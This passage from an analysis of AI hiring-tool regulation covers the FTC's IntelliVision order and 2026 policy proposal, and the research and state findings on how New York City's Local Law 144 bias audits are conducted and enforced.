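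Legal penalties depend on somebody being able to prove a violation, and the FTC's approach in the IntelliVision case makes that easier. Its *Complaint* relied partly on government test results, but it also treated making a claim without evidence as a violation in itself. Under that approach, the agency does not have to prove that a product is biased, because the company has to show that it had good reason to claim the product was not. This helps greatly with hiring software, since no government laboratory has the right answers to test it against.

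The FTC's *Decision and Order* applies the same principle to IntelliVision for 20 years. The company may not claim that its face recognition is accurate or unbiased without competent and reliable testing to support the claim. Qualified people must carry out the tests objectively, using methods experts generally accept. The company must record the results, the number of people whose images it used, the source of those images, and anything that contradicts its findings. It may run the tests itself, but the FTC can demand the records and pose as a customer to check what it tells buyers.

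IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order contains no fine, so the company faced only legal costs and bad publicity. Breaking the order would be more expensive, because the FTC can seek up to $51,744 for each violation, and the records make violations easier to detect. IntelliVision therefore has a good reason to be honest from now on. Other vendors can reasonably expect a first false claim to bring a similar order with no fine, which is far less than 400 per sale.

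The FTC has since shifted its focus. On 1 July 2026 the agency, now chaired by Ferguson, proposed a policy under which companies that distort their AI systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological objectives could be deceiving consumers. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that such distortion could include training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against specific groups. According to the law firm briefing *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), the proposal carries out an executive order in which President Trump told the agency to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The order singled out Colorado's AI law, which the state has since revised.

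A group of State Attorneys General (2026) objected that AI models are not inherently unbiased and that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug". They also said that state and federal AI laws can coexist.

The proposal is compatible with the IntelliVision order, since a company can be liable both for claiming without testing that its product is free of bias and for secretly altering its outputs. But the proposal could make honesty less profitable. If correcting for bias exposed a vendor to legal risks that cost it 5 per sale, an honest vendor in the example would earn 45 instead of 50, and the fine needed to deter false claims at a 5% detection rate would rise from 400 to 500. Vendors might avoid that risk by openly describing their corrections, because the proposal targets undisclosed objectives.

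## What New York City's mandatory bias audits showed

Voluntary certification depends on someone being willing to pay for it, and employers who buy hiring software may not be. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Two teams of researchers have since studied the audits employers published, and state auditors have studied how the city enforces the law.

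### A law without a pass mark

The law covers software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, wrote rules that narrow it to employers that rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's. If two employers buy the same tool and only one gives its score the most weight, only that one needs an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered.

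The auditor of a covered tool calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Dividing each by the highest rate gives impact ratios of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for suspecting discrimination, so the women's ratio of exactly 0.8 would not raise that concern.

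Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. Under this law, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 may keep using it after publishing the figure. In its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP confirms that employers need not take any specific action on bad results, but reminds them that other laws prohibit discrimination.

Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use such a tool, and what it will assess, at least ten business days before using it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

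That is a serious sum only if the city is likely to catch the employer. If the chance of being caught were 5%, the expected cost of a year without an audit would be about $27,000. But an employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives evidence to any rejected applicant who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise some clients that breaking the city's law is the smaller risk.

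### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

To find out how many employers were complying, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

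Researchers found no audit for about 95% of employers, but this doesn't show that all of those employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might not give the tool's score enough weight to bring it under the law. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or have commissioned one and withheld the results. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

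The employers' replies did not settle the matter. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law changed that employer's practice, but nobody can say whether human recruiters treat its New York applicants more fairly.

The sample was limited mostly to employers that hire Cornell graduates, who tend to go into professional jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The law had also been in force for only a few months. But the low count is unlikely to be due to a lack of effort by the students. They clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in their searches, which is probably more than most applicants would, and often gave up without finding anything.

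The audits the students found were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. This may reflect which employers publish their audits more than the tools themselves. People in the auditing industry told interviewers for a companion study that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditing firms said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching, and did not answer when the researchers asked about it.

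### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over 18 months assembling a larger collection. They found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, that employers and vendors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one.

This collection looks less favourable, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. An audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%, so the figure does not mean that half the tools are biased. When Gerchick and colleagues counted each breakdown separately (by sex, by race, and by the two combined), 23% of the results included a ratio below 0.8. None of these low results came from comparing men with women alone. In 41% of them, a group of non-White applicants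 had a rate below four-fifths of a White group's rate, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

Some low ratios will be due to chance in small groups. DCWP's rules include a worked example with 14 combinations of sex and race, and the only one with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could have omitted these women. Leaving out small groups is statistically defensible, but it means audits often give no information about Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

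Even so, the law deserves credit for making these figures public. Before 2023, an outsider would usually have needed a lawsuit or a vendor's cooperation to see them. Dozens of employers and vendors have now published numbers, many unflattering, that a researcher or an applicant's lawyer can follow up.

An audit may reveal little about the employer that posted it, because the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different positions. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data, or if it is using the tool for the first time and has no data of its own. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain some of the same results, which pooling would explain. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that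 posted the audit. Pooling can also hide gaps in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an online test, and 50 of each score above the median, but 15 of the 20 highest scorers are men. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1 for women. If an employer interviewed only the top 20, the women's ratio would be 0.33 (5 women to 15 men). Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, which would reveal this gap.

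Some audits did not use real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there is too little historical data, and DCWP decided not to set any requirements for it, to leave room for good practice to develop. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a Python random-number function. If every group's scores are drawn at random in the same way, about half of each group will score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1, whatever the real tool does. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

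### Applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded

Missing information about real applicants is a much more common problem than invented applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors must report the number of such applicants but leave them out of the ratios. DCWP does not allow auditors to use software to estimate race or sex.

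Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these missing applicants could change the results. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The rate is lowest if all *x* applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and highest if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all.

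In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. Suppose it also screened 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 0.27. Dividing that by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio of 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 women instead, their rate would be 90/150, or 0.6, and the ratio would be 1.2. The audit would report 0.8, but the true ratio could indicate anything from serious adverse impact on women to a moderate advantage for them.

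By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants were split among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.64.

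The 28% is probably closer to the truth, but its assumption could fail if applicants who expect discrimination are more reluctant to state their race. The unknown group would then contain more of the people the audit is meant to protect. Both percentages show how often the published figures are too incomplete to rule out adverse impact, not how many tools have it.

Auditors could narrow the range with almost no extra work. They may not know the sex of the 50 missing applicants, but they can find out how many the tool selected. If it selected 20, then at worst the 30 it rejected were all women and the 20 it selected were all men. With the men's rate held at 0.5 as before, the women's rate would be 40/130 and their ratio 0.62. At best the 20 were women and the 30 were men, which gives a rate of 60/120 and a ratio of 1. A range of 0.62 to 1 is still wide, but much more informative than 0.53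 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report selection rates for unknown applicants, which the law does not currently require.

### From an audit to a sales claim

Most of these audits have so many gaps that a careful reader would draw few conclusions from them, but vendors have been bolder. One wrote that its audit had ensured that "our candidate screening features are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit omitted the number of applicants in each group and whether any had been left out because their race or sex was unknown.

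A dashboard that the auditor Warden AI produced for the vendor Beamery showed every result in green, for "clear", using only test data. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool in any respect. Employers may not publish the failures, so this does not prove that the auditor is lenient, but it does mean that readers learn little from a pass.

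The law requires a table of ratios for sex and race, but it does not require the tool to be free of bias. It also leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday. An employer can therefore comply fully and still use a tool that discriminates, which is an example of means-ends decoupling. The vendors also present compliance with this disclosure rule as evidence of fairness. Some news coverage overstated what the law requires. According to one 2023 headline, companies would "have to prove their AI hiring software isn't sexist or racist".

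### Who checks the auditors

Employers or vendors choose the auditor, and DCWP neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them. The rules disqualify anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. But an auditor that meets these conditions still wants the client to come back next year. A member of the public raised this problem in January 2023, in a comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, DCWP's web page for the draft rules. He said that financial regulators oversee auditors as well as the firms they audit, and asked for similar oversight of bias auditors, which the final rules did not include.

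That leaves DCWP to catch bad audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

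According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits and so has an interest in how strictly the city reviews them. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published, so DCWP had been checking employers that outside researchers had already found, all of which had at least published something.

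For other employers, the agency relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

Better call handling would help only to a limited extent, because applicants seldom know they have anything to complain about. DCWP asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation. Applicants whose employers unlawfully sent no notice are the least likely to know about the tool or the violation. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice, but not about a badly done audit.

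DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because null compliance would make such evidence hard to see even if most employers were breaking the law. The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency declined to look into why complaints were so rare, set up ways to find violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

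DCWP has since become a more forceful agency. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's plans for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

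It is too early to tell how much of this will reach hiring software. In July 2026 the city's website still listed the 2023 rules as the ones in force. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes the chapter that contains those rules, but the planned changes concern hidden fees, subscriptions, funeral prices and tax preparers. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

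Extra staff could quickly help DCWP check the audits that employers have already published, in which the Comptroller's reviewers found 17 potential problems that anyone with the time and training might have spotted. Employers that have published nothing are harder to check, because DCWP would have to find out what software each one uses and how much weight it gives the software's score. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the agency no power to seek out this information, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the agency had that power and rarely used it.
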